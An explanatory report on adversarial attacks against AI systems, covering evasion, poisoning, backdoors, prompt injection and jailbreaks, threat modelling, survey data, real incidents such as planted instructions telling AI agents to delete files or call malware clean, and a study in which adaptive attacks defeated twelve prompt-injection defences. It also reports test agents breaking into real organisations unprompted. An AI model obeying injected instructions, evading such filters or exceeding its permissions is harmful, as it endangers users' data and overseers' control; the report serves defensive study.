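# Adversarial attacks on AI-enabled systems: fast deployment and security assurance

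## What adversarial attacks are and why AI products are exposed to them

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model err, leak information or act for the attacker. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and defences against them. Researchers were fooling spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method for fooling neural networks. Models now screen email, compare faces and flag fraud, and as software agents they send messages and run code for their users. An AI-enabled system is a product or service in which a model makes or shapes decisions. It also includes the software, data and people around the model, and an attacker may target any of these parts.

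The most widely used vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published that March as AI 100-2e2025. It covers attacks and defences, and discusses at some length the reasons to distrust the defences.

### How a model learns a rule

Unlike ordinary software, a learned model follows a rule that no programmer wrote. Developers collect examples labelled with the correct answers, such as emails marked "spam" or "legitimate", and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The resulting rule may consist of millions of numbers, and the only evidence for it is its accuracy on those examples.

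So training favors any rule that works, regardless of why it works. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise. It defines a feature as any function g that turns an input x into a number, such as a score for how furry a picture looks. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right label. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has altered every input, within some limit, in whatever way lowers the average most. Many features are useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, so a model learns both, and an attacker can exploit the ones that are not robust.

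The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from an experiment with relabelled pictures. The researchers chose a new class for each training picture, altered the picture very slightly until a standard model assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it to match. To a person, every picture in the new set looks mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". Yet a new model trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary, unaltered photographs. In the version where the researchers picked the new classes at random, almost nothing except the near-invisible alterations connected pictures to labels, so the alterations must have carried real information about cats and dogs. The model had learned true patterns in the data that people don't see.

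### The attack types

Vassilev and colleagues divide AI into predictive systems, which sort or score things, and generative systems, which produce text, images or code. When they wrote, most industrial applications were still predictive. Six attack types matter most for deployment decisions.

Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong output. For example, a person wearing glasses with specially printed frames can cause a face recognition system to identify them as someone else.

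Poisoning means tampering with training data or model components so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, a spammer sends messages full of words from normal business mail. A filter that retrains on them begins to block normal business mail too, until its owner switches it off.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known 2017 case in which a road-sign reader mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign once someone sticks a yellow square on it. The reader behaves normally without the sticker, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor to a buyer.

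Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it. For example, a rival could send a fraud-scoring service thousands of made-up transactions and train its own model on the scores. The copy will not be exact, but if it is close enough, an attacker can work out evasions against it in private and then use them on the original.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and the victim is usually the user.

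A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who writes an input that gets a language model to do something its developer has forbidden, for instance by presenting the request as role-play.

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what the attacker must control, which is often the more practical way to look at them:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Where NIST places it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input, or at least the ability to query the model | Predictive |
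| Poisoning | Some training data, or the model itself | Both |
| Backdoor | Usually training data and the later input that carries the trigger | Both |
| Model extraction | Query access | Both |
| Prompt injection | A document, web page or message that the model will read | Generative |
| Jailbreak | Query access | Generative |

Half of these rows require nothing more than the access an ordinary customer has.

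### Evasion as a mathematical problem

Evasion has the cleanest formal statement, and much of the field's measurement rests on it. Given an input x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

Here f is the trained model, which takes an input and returns an answer. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the colour values of a photograph's pixels. The attacker adds the change d, a list of the same length, to x number by number. The size of the change is ‖d‖, which researchers often define as the largest shift in any single number, and e is the limit on that size. On a colour scale from 0 to 255, a limit of e = 8/255 means no value may change by more than eight steps. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer t, such as a colleague's identity, replaces the first condition with f(x + d) = t.

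A toy model shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose it takes the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32-pixel photograph (three per pixel, rescaled to run from 0 to 1), multiplies each by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker who shifts every value by 8/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.017. A developer who tests the model on grainy photographs will therefore miss the problem, even though an attacker can move the total more than fifty times as far as the noise does.

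Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that formula:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted d of L(θ, x + d, y) ].

The attacker tries to find the inner maximum and the developer the outer minimum. If the whole expression comes out near zero, no permitted change fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses. But for a real neural network, nobody can be sure of having found the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran a standard search from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures and kept reaching nearly the same worst loss. They conjectured that no other attack that uses the slope of the loss would do much better.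 This conjecture is reasonable, but it is much weaker than a guarantee against every permitted change.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within a stated limit. Testers measure it by running attacks, so the published figure is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack and 64% against weaker attackers without access to its internals. Progress since then has been modest. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.6% at e = 8/255 for a network trained on attacked examples, which means it still misclassified more than a third of the inputs.

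Attack success rate, the other common measure, is easy to misread because people use it for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of attacked cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. If a tester tries a hundred prompts on each of ten forbidden tasks and gets exactly one success per task, the rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by cases. A vendor can truthfully report either number, but only the rate by cases matters to an attacker who is willing to keep trying.

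A fair objection to this formalism is that real attackers rarely use it. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, argue that someone with ordinary access to the surrounding computers will often find it easier to tamper with the model file or the data than to compute an optimal d. The size limit is also only a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, and in other settings it isn't useful. A malware author, for example, can change a program as much as he likes provided it still runs. The formal problem works best as a test of the worst case. It can reveal a weakness in a model, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to changes outside the limit.

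### Why a learned weakness is not a software bug

Developers can usually trace a conventional software vulnerability to a specific place in the code, such as a missing check. They fix it, test the change, and release a patch for customers to install. A learned model's error comes from all its weights together, so there is no line to correct. Developers can add the misjudged input to the training data with the correct label and retrain the model, but this changes the rule it applies to every input, and they have to test it again to find out how.

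Retraining doesn't reliably remove the problem either, because a model retrained on similar data is likely to pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why an attack designed on one model so often works on another.

Crawford and colleagues show that this is only part of the explanation. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of identical design from different random starting points and checked whether those four also reacted to the altered picture. If they did, the weakness came from the data and every copy shared it; if not, it was a blind spot of one particular set of weights, which the paper calls an adversarial bug. Of the pictures that a standard attack produced, 95% kept the attacker's label after mild cropping, rotation and colour shifts. When the researchers designed alterations that would not transfer to other copies,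 86% of the pictures went back to the correct label under the same treatment. Very small alterations often exploited blind spots, while larger ones mostly exploited weaknesses that came from the data.

Retraining a product's model therefore leaves the weakness that comes from the data in place and probably replaces one set of blind spots with another. Cleaning the data is not a reliable fix either. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt a training set to contain mainly robust features and reported that ordinary training on it gave good robust accuracy. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the exercise, the model's robust accuracy was 2.0% at e = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for training on attacked examples, and they found fragile features still present in the supposedly clean set. They worked with small image collections and describe the two kinds of weakness as ends of a spectrum, so the exact proportions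 won't carry over to a malware filter or a chatbot.

Backdoors can also be hard to remove. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a backdoor planted in a pre-trained language model survived both the customer's further training and additional safety training. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Databases once had a similar flaw, and programmers fixed it by passing commands and data separately. Developers have trained models to give some parts of the stream more weight than others, which helps, but attackers can target this learned behavior as they can any other.

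### Why the stakes rise as models spread

AI products are exposed partly because models increasingly act as gatekeepers. When a model blocks malware, the attacker has a reason to try again, and any malicious file it wrongly passes raises no alarm. Defenders already use AI for threat detection and response, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, and the December 2025 draft makes AI-enabled cyber defence one of its three focus areas. Simple changes can be enough to evade a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages for which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the model had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial ones, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

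Many products also share one base model. A few companies train large foundation models on broad data, and many others adapt these models or call them over the internet, so a weakness in the base model may reach products whose makers never saw the training data. Vassilev of NIST said in a June 2026 agency announcement that once hackers find such a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another company's system soon afterwards. The channels that distribute models are exposed too. Smith and Ingram note that security researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, in early 2024, and that models exploiting the same flaw were still appearing a year later. These files contained conventional malware that ran when someone loaded them, rather than learned backdoors, but a backdoored model would spread the same way and be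 much harder to detect.

Sources disagree somewhat about how exposed the largest models are to poisoning. *Safeguarding AI*, Fatima's primer for policymakers from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, suggests that models trained on large and varied data may be less prone to it than models trained on small, specific sets. Vassilev and colleagues see scale as a weakness, because large training sets are often lists of web addresses, some of the domains behind them are for sale, and an attacker may need only a relatively small portion of the total. The second view seems safer to plan on, since a large volume of clean data helps little against an attacker who wants the model to misbehave on one rare phrase.

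Agents are programs in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools. A prompt injection that makes a chatbot write something wrong can make an agent send a file, run a command or make a payment, because the agent has permission to do so. Smith and Ingram point to a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which the documents that guide the model could have led it to leak data. Agents are also harder to contain. The usual first step in a security incident is to disconnect the affected computer. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, attended by more than 400 people, warned that this may not stop a compromised agent with access to several other services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

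### Security assurance and the pull of release

Security assurance is evidence and argument giving justified confidence that a system meets stated security requirements. The requirements need to be specific, because no one can show that an AI assistant is simply "secure". One specific requirement is that no document the assistant reads can cause it to send salary data outside the company. A developer can gather evidence for this, perhaps by denying the assistant any way to send data at all.

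If the requirement depends on the model itself behaving well, there is little evidence that it will be met. Cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another team broke thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Some methods do give guarantees against changes below a set size, but they reduce accuracy or require more computing time, and formal verification has so far been difficult to scale to large networks.

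Theoretical results also support this. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a language model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out. In May 2026 Vassilev went further and published a proof that no finite set of guardrails (constraints meant to make a system refuse forbidden requests) withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931.

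The proof establishes that a successful prompt exists but doesn't show how to find it, and most attackers care about how hard it is to find. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, prepare to limit damage and recover, and aim to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have. On this view, testing before release is still worthwhile because it blocks attacks that take little effort. But testing is never finished, because a result covers only one version of a system and the attacks known at the time, and either can change within a week.

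An AI product brings benefits from the day it is released, and competitors are releasing theirs too. Release also gives developers experience they cannot get in a laboratory, because real users and attackers do things that testers did not think of. Fatima argues for developing secure systems alongside efficient deployment timelines and warns that excessive precaution would do harm by holding back innovation. That position is reasonable, and probably right for a tool that suggests film titles. It is harder to accept for an agent with access to a company's payments, where developers may learn of a weakness only when an attacker uses it to steal money. Assurance takes time and never ends, so whoever approves a release does so on incomplete evidence. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how organisations should make that decision, and they recommend no acceptable level of risk because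 it depends too heavily on the particular use.

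## Working out which attacks a system faces

Nobody can test a system against every possible attack, so a team has to decide which ones matter before it spends money on tests or defences. Teams usually do this by writing a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can reach. Security engineers were writing threat models long before machine learning became common. Writing one for an AI-enabled system is difficult because thousands of research papers describe possible attacks, but there are few records of what criminals have actually done.

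### The steps of a threat model

The first step is to identify the assets, meaning whatever the owner could lose. The model may be one of them, but the valuable assets are often around it, such as the computers behind a malware filter or the mailbox an assistant can open. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, recommends drawing a diagram of the whole system. The diagram should show the data flows, the outside services, the points where a person makes a decision, and the trust boundaries, where material from a less trusted source comes in.

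Without the diagram, it is easy to analyse only the model, and that can be badly misleading. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. One layer checks for automated activity, another for fake or stolen accounts, and another for behaviour that ordinary users don't show. Only the last layer classifies posts by their content, using the kind of model that researchers typically attack. Many papers assume that a spammer can query such a model as often as he likes and see every output. On Facebook, the automation layer would stop him, and he wouldn't know which layer had caught him.

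The next step is to identify the attackers and their motives. A ransomware gang wants money and will soon try again, whereas a job applicant wants one good score from a screening tool. Motives matter because attackers may have easier ways to get what they want. Someone who could defeat a face check with weeks of computation, for example, may find it easier to bribe a clerk.

The team then writes down what each attacker knows. Researchers usually call an attacker "white-box" if he knows everything about the model and "black-box" if he knows nothing, but Apruzzese and colleagues found papers using both terms in conflicting ways. For example, white-box attackers have the training data in only some papers. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the terms and stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each component is perfect, limited or zero. The team needs to describe the attacker's access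 just as precisely, because "access to the model" could mean reading its weights, changing them, or sending it ten queries a day and getting back a yes or no.

The last factor is what a successful attack would cost each side. Suppose an attack costs the attacker C and has probability p of earning B. The attacker has a reason to try it only if pB > C. The defender's risk is the likelihood of the attack multiplied by the damage, and a countermeasure makes sense if it reduces that risk by more than it costs. Apruzzese and colleagues present the same reasoning as a set of grids, and complain that 27% of the 88 research papers they reviewed did not mention cost.

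Cheap attacks can be profitable even when they nearly always fail. In a hypothetical case, a fraudster spends $50 to send 10,000 emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants. If one in a thousand works and each success earns him $500, he takes in $5,000. His victims may lose far more, because cleaning up after a leak also costs them money.

ATLAS is a useful checklist for this. The July 2026 release groups attack techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as reconnaissance or getting data out. Each technique also has a maturity rating. The lowest is Feasible, which means the technique has been shown to work in a research or academic setting (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025), and above it are Demonstrated and Realized. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users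 sort techniques by this rating, and a move to monthly releases. A team short of time could reasonably start with the Realized techniques, but the rating describes a technique in general, so the team still has to work out whether each one applies to its system.

### A malware filter and an email assistant

For a filter that scans every file arriving on a company's computers, for example, the main asset is the network it protects. Another is the company's ability to work, which suffers if the filter blocks legitimate software. The likely attackers are criminals who write or rent malware. They don't have the model's weights, but they may be able to buy the same product and test files against it in private. They can change any part of a malicious file as long as it still runs. They may also be able to influence the training data, because security companies share malware samples through public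 platforms. One successful attack could let in ransomware, although backups and other defences limit the loss.

Some assistants built on language models can read an employee's email and send replies. The assets are the contents of the mailbox and the ability to write in the employee's name. Anyone who knows the employee's address can put text in front of the model by sending an email. An attacker needs no technical knowledge of the model and can practise on their own subscription. A successful attack might leak a contract or send colleagues a fraudulent payment request from the employee's real account.

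| Attack | Malware filter | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | High: every malware author needs it and can keep trying | Low: it is easier to give the assistant instructions |
| Poisoning | Medium: outsiders can submit samples | Low: the attacker would have to reach the base model's training data |
| Backdoor | Low to medium: depends on who supplies the model | Low: few attackers could plant one, though the damage could be great |
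| Model extraction | Medium: a copy allows private practice | Low: a subscription does the same job |
| Prompt injection | Low, unless a language model examines the files | High: anyone can send an email |
| Jailbreak | None: users don't give the filter instructions | Low: users can already read their own mail |
| Tampered add-on or update | Medium: one bad update reaches every computer | High: add-ons handle the same mail |

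An attacker can carry out the attack in the last row without touching the model, so it is not one of the six types from the previous section, but it still belongs in the threat model. The ratings are judgements, and details of a particular system could change them. A filter trained only on files that the vendor's own staff collected would face less poisoning, and a prompt injection could do much less through an assistant that can draft replies but not send them. Still, a team that reused the filter's test plan for the assistant would spend most of its time on the wrong attack.

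### What practitioners reported

Rankings like these are based on reasoning about attackers, and it would be good to check them against what attackers do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) tried to find out in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* by surveying 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said they had encountered a circumvention of an AI-based system or workflow, and eight of those reported more than four.

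When the researchers asked what had happened, only five replies (3.6% of the sample) described adversarial attacks. Three were about evasion. In one, job seekers spammed a system to improve their chances. The other two concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, though the respondents doubted these were intentional. The remaining two replies were about poisoning. One was a vague report that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, workers who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

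Of the other 19 replies, six described data breaches, four described ordinary security incidents such as criminals mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers, and nine were too vague to classify. That leaves two reasonably clear accounts of deliberate attacks on a model, by job seekers and disgruntled labellers, neither of which required any mathematics.

The 3.6% figure is probably too low, though it is hard to say by how much. Some of the nine vague replies may have concerned real attacks. Up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience, who were less likely to have seen an attack. One respondent mentioned another case only while answering a different question, describing users who tested comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse models, then shared their findings.

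Grosse and colleagues also described several attacks without naming them and asked why each was or wasn't relevant. People who thought an attack relevant often cited its consequences. They mentioned a data breach in 21 replies about membership inference, in which an attacker queries a model to learn whether a particular record was in its training data. They mentioned the loss of intellectual property in eight replies about model extraction. The most common reason for considering evasion relevant was harm to the model's performance (11 replies). For poisoning, it was that the attack fitted the respondent's own application (10 replies).

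Respondents who thought an attack irrelevant mostly cited lack of access. In 14 replies they wrote that no outsider could reach the training data, and in 11 they dismissed evasion because no attacker could get at the inputs. Thirteen respondents considered model extraction irrelevant because of how they used the model, and seven because outsiders couldn't query it. Others doubted that anyone would bother to attack. These are the right kinds of argument for a threat model, although some were mistaken. Five of the replies dismissing evasion were about training data, which evasion doesn't involve.

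Respondents reported which of seven security measures, such as documentation or a plan for incidents, their organisation had in place. Three things predicted the number of measures: whether the respondent had encountered a circumvention, how likely they thought one was in the next year, and how far along the organisation was in using machine learning. Company size did not. Respondents who said they knew about adversarial machine learning also reported more measures. A single survey can't show whether organisations add defences after an attack or whether those with more defences notice more attacks. Nothing the researchers tested predicted who had encountered a circumvention, so a small company can't assume that its size protects it.

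### Documented cases

The best-known criminal case of evasion is a fraud in China. Two people obtained photographs of strangers' faces, turned them into video, and fed the video to a local tax system's face recognition in place of the phone's camera image. They then issued false invoices worth tens of millions of dollars. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a review of supposedly real-world attacks taken mainly from ATLAS, lists a government tax theft under evasion and names auditing the model's predictions among the remedies. The model correctly matched the faces it received, so the attackers did not need to find a weakness in how it recognised them. The system failed because it accepted the substituted video as the camera's image.

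The poisoning at VirusTotal, a platform where people share and scan suspicious files, is harder to interpret. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a tool that rewrites code automatically to turn one file into many variants, all with the same compile time, and many such samples had reached the platform within a short period. Some of the variants wouldn't run, but detectors still classified them as that ransomware. This happened in a live system, but the AVID entry identifies no culprit or motive, and the poisoning might have been an experiment. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since demonstrated a more deliberate version, adding small malicious patterns to harmless software so that antivirus engines label it as malware and mislead any model trained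 on those labels. Their demonstration supports the "medium" rating for poisoning but doesn't show that criminals do it.

ATLAS makes this distinction explicit by marking each case as an Incident or an Exercise. Thirteen consecutive cases that MITRE added between December 2025 and March 2026 comprise eight exercises and five incidents. In two of the incidents the attackers used a language model service as a tool for hacking ordinary computers. The other three bear directly on the filter and the assistant:

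- In June 2025 Check Point Research, part of a security company, reported a malware prototype containing a message to any language model that might examine it, with instructions to report that the file was clean. The models that the researchers tried were not fooled.
- In July 2025 an attacker slipped code into an extension for Amazon Q, a programming assistant, that told the AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the extension for several days. A syntax error kept the code from running.
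- In September 2025 someone who had published a working connector between AI agents and the email service Postmark, without being Postmark, released a new version that secretly copied every email to himself. By then users were downloading it more than 1,000 times a week.

Only the Postmark attack succeeded, and the thief got the emails without deceiving a model at all.

The exercises show what attackers could have done. In January 2026 a researcher published a rigged add-on for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. Sixteen people downloaded and ran it within eight hours, and he used his access only to warn them. In February researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that hidden text on a web page could make OpenClaw run a script that planted lasting instructions, which an attacker could use to keep giving it orders. That month MITRE (2026)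 published an investigation of attacks on OpenClaw, in which it looked for techniques that many of them shared, because a defender could stop several attacks by blocking one such technique.

Prompt injection works against deployed assistants, and malicious people have tried related methods on real products. None of these thirteen cases shows a criminal making money from a prompt injection. This doesn't prove that it hasn't happened, but for now the "high" rating for the email assistant is based more on ease of access than on recorded losses.

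### Do real attackers use machine learning?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly don't compute gradients, although most published evasion attacks rely on them. Gradients measure how each small change to an input would move the model's answer. The paper's main evidence is the study, also cited by Vassilev and colleagues, of 100 apparently evasive phishing pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain. On 25 pages the attacker had changed the style of the company's name, on 23 the logo was blurry, and 16 left out the name. Phishers have used tricks like these against text recognition for decades.

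The researchers admit that they can't be certain how these pages were made unless they ask the attackers. They also studied only pages the detector was uncertain about, so they would have missed any attack that made it confident a phishing page was safe. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

Their economic argument is stronger. They quote a July 2022 Twitter thread in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, not computing an adversarial example.

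A competition to disguise phishing pages from seven detectors also shows why labour matters. The winning team of two needed only 320 queries but took 42 days, while one person who finished third used 608 queries and took 12 days. Researchers who count queries would rate the winners' attack as more efficient, but it would cost a criminal more in wages.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their systems. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the answers, and a quarter (25.1%) gave them no access. Only 4.1% of systems met the conditions for evasion by an attacker who also has the model itself, compared with 34.6% for an attacker who doesn't.

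The researchers concluded that academic work often overstates what an attacker can do. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that an attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, but at most about a tenth of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. Attacks that need between 100 and 1,000 queries are popular in research, but only 4.8% of respondents set a query limit in that range. Limits below 100 (15.6%) and no limit at all (15.5%) were more common. Still, all six attacks the researchers studied were possible against some of the systems. Nearly half of respondents (48.1%) also adapted models from third parties, which an attacker could exploit without access to the respondents' own data.

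More recent work hasn't overturned the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. However, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than sophisticated ones and just as hard to defend against. The two kinds of attack also aren't sharply distinct. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker without gradients as one who tries random changes and keeps the best, which is much the same search as a gradient-based attack but less efficient.

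One reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that few organisations look for attacks. The phishing company had the evasive pages in its own logs, but two researchers had to go through thousands of screenshots to find them. In the 2022 survey, only 28.7% of participants said they knew anything about adversarial machine learning, and people who don't know what an attack looks like will tend to record it as an ordinary error. We would therefore expect few recorded attacks if attacks were rare, but also if nobody were checking for them.

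The other reply is that agents change attackers' incentives. The 2023 survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it has little bearing on an assistant that reads email. An attacker who fools a spam filter gets one message delivered, but one who fools the assistant may get a whole mailbox just by writing a persuasive paragraph. This fits the economic argument. If attackers choose whatever is easy and profitable, we should expect them to use prompt injection wherever an agent has access to something worth stealing, and a team should rate it as a high risk even if few victims are known so far.

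### What counts of "AI incidents" include

Surveys seem to provide the missing record of agent incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents had at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. The alliance, an industry non-profit, collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

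An "incident" here need not involve an attacker. The reported consequences include data exposure (61%) and operational disruption (43%), and Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* also lists unintended actions in business processes (41%). An agent that emailed a price list to the wrong customer would count, whether it made a mistake or a criminal tricked it. The published results don't show how many incidents were of each kind. Such figures also differ between studies. BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations* reports that another study by the alliance, commissioned by the security company Zenity, put the share of firms with an agent security incident at 47%.

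Some serious incidents have no outside attacker. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks* describes how prototype agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real organisations during the companies' own tests, without anyone telling them to. A survey could count these incidents as attacks on the victims or as failures by the developers to control their agents.

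The 65% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often anyone attacks an agent, though it is reasonable evidence that agents cause trouble. The survey also found that 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. This may be more useful for a threat model, because a team can't list the assets, attackers or access of a system it doesn't know it has.

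## Testing resistance to attack before release

Once a team has decided which attacks matter most, it can try them on its own system before an attacker does. Security engineers call this red-teaming. The email assistant from the threat model is a useful example.

### The test procedure

A test needs a requirement specific enough that testers can tell whether the system has failed it. For the assistant, the requirement could be "No email from an outsider can make it send a message that its user didn't ask for", which they can check in the outbox.

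The team should define a successful attack before it sees any results. Otherwise, people can end up disputing whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. A written definition won't end every such dispute, but without one a developer can decide afterwards that an embarrassing output was harmless.

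The next decision is how much access and effort to allow the attacker. Testers might see the model's weights, a filter's confidence score, or only the assistant's final reply, and they might have ten attempts per task or ten thousand. Cryptographers have assumed since the 1880s that the enemy knows how a system works. That is a sensible default here too, because designs leak and staff take their knowledge with them when they leave.

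The team then attacks the system, starting with the attacks that need the fewest resources, which are known ones from a public collection. If these succeed, there is little point in going further until someone has fixed the problem. The team then runs adaptive attacks, tailored to this particular defence, before skilled people attack by hand. It helps to run every attack on a copy with the defence switched off as well, because the team learns nothing about the defence from an attack that fails on both copies.

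The team also needs to check that the assistant still does its job, because an assistant that refuses every request would pass any attack test. The final report should give the attack success rate, the number of attempts and cases it is based on, the access the attackers had, and a range for the true rate.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Many developers have tested only against known attacks, which can give badly misleading results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

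Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds text automatically optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Another three (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate models that screen text: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

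The remaining two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as likely to contain instructions if the model fails. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with only a harmless request to summarise what it read. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the document, not the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

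All the attacks followed one loop: propose some text, score how close it came to working, keep the best candidates, and use them to write new ones. Four families of attack carried out these steps in different ways.

- Gradient attacks proved unreliable on language models, and the researchers used them only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for progress. For each case the attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and its weights changed as it learned.
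- Search attacks breed text much as a farmer breeds cattle. One language model writes variations on the best earlier attempts, another scores them from 1 to 10, and the process continues for up to 800 queries.
- People attacked by hand in an online competition, with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Several tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an assistant handles messages, files and travel bookings. AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack template, so the researchers could compare that template with their search on the same 80 cases. The rates below are per case, not per attempt.

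| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The Protect AI row leaves out some tasks that the filter made impossible by redacting the secret the attacker wanted.

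The defences outside this table did no better. MetaSecAlign, itself a model, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and every case tested against StruQ and Data Sentinel. These last four results come from different benchmarks, and success against StruQ only meant making the model print a chosen phrase, so the results are not a sound basis for ranking the defences.

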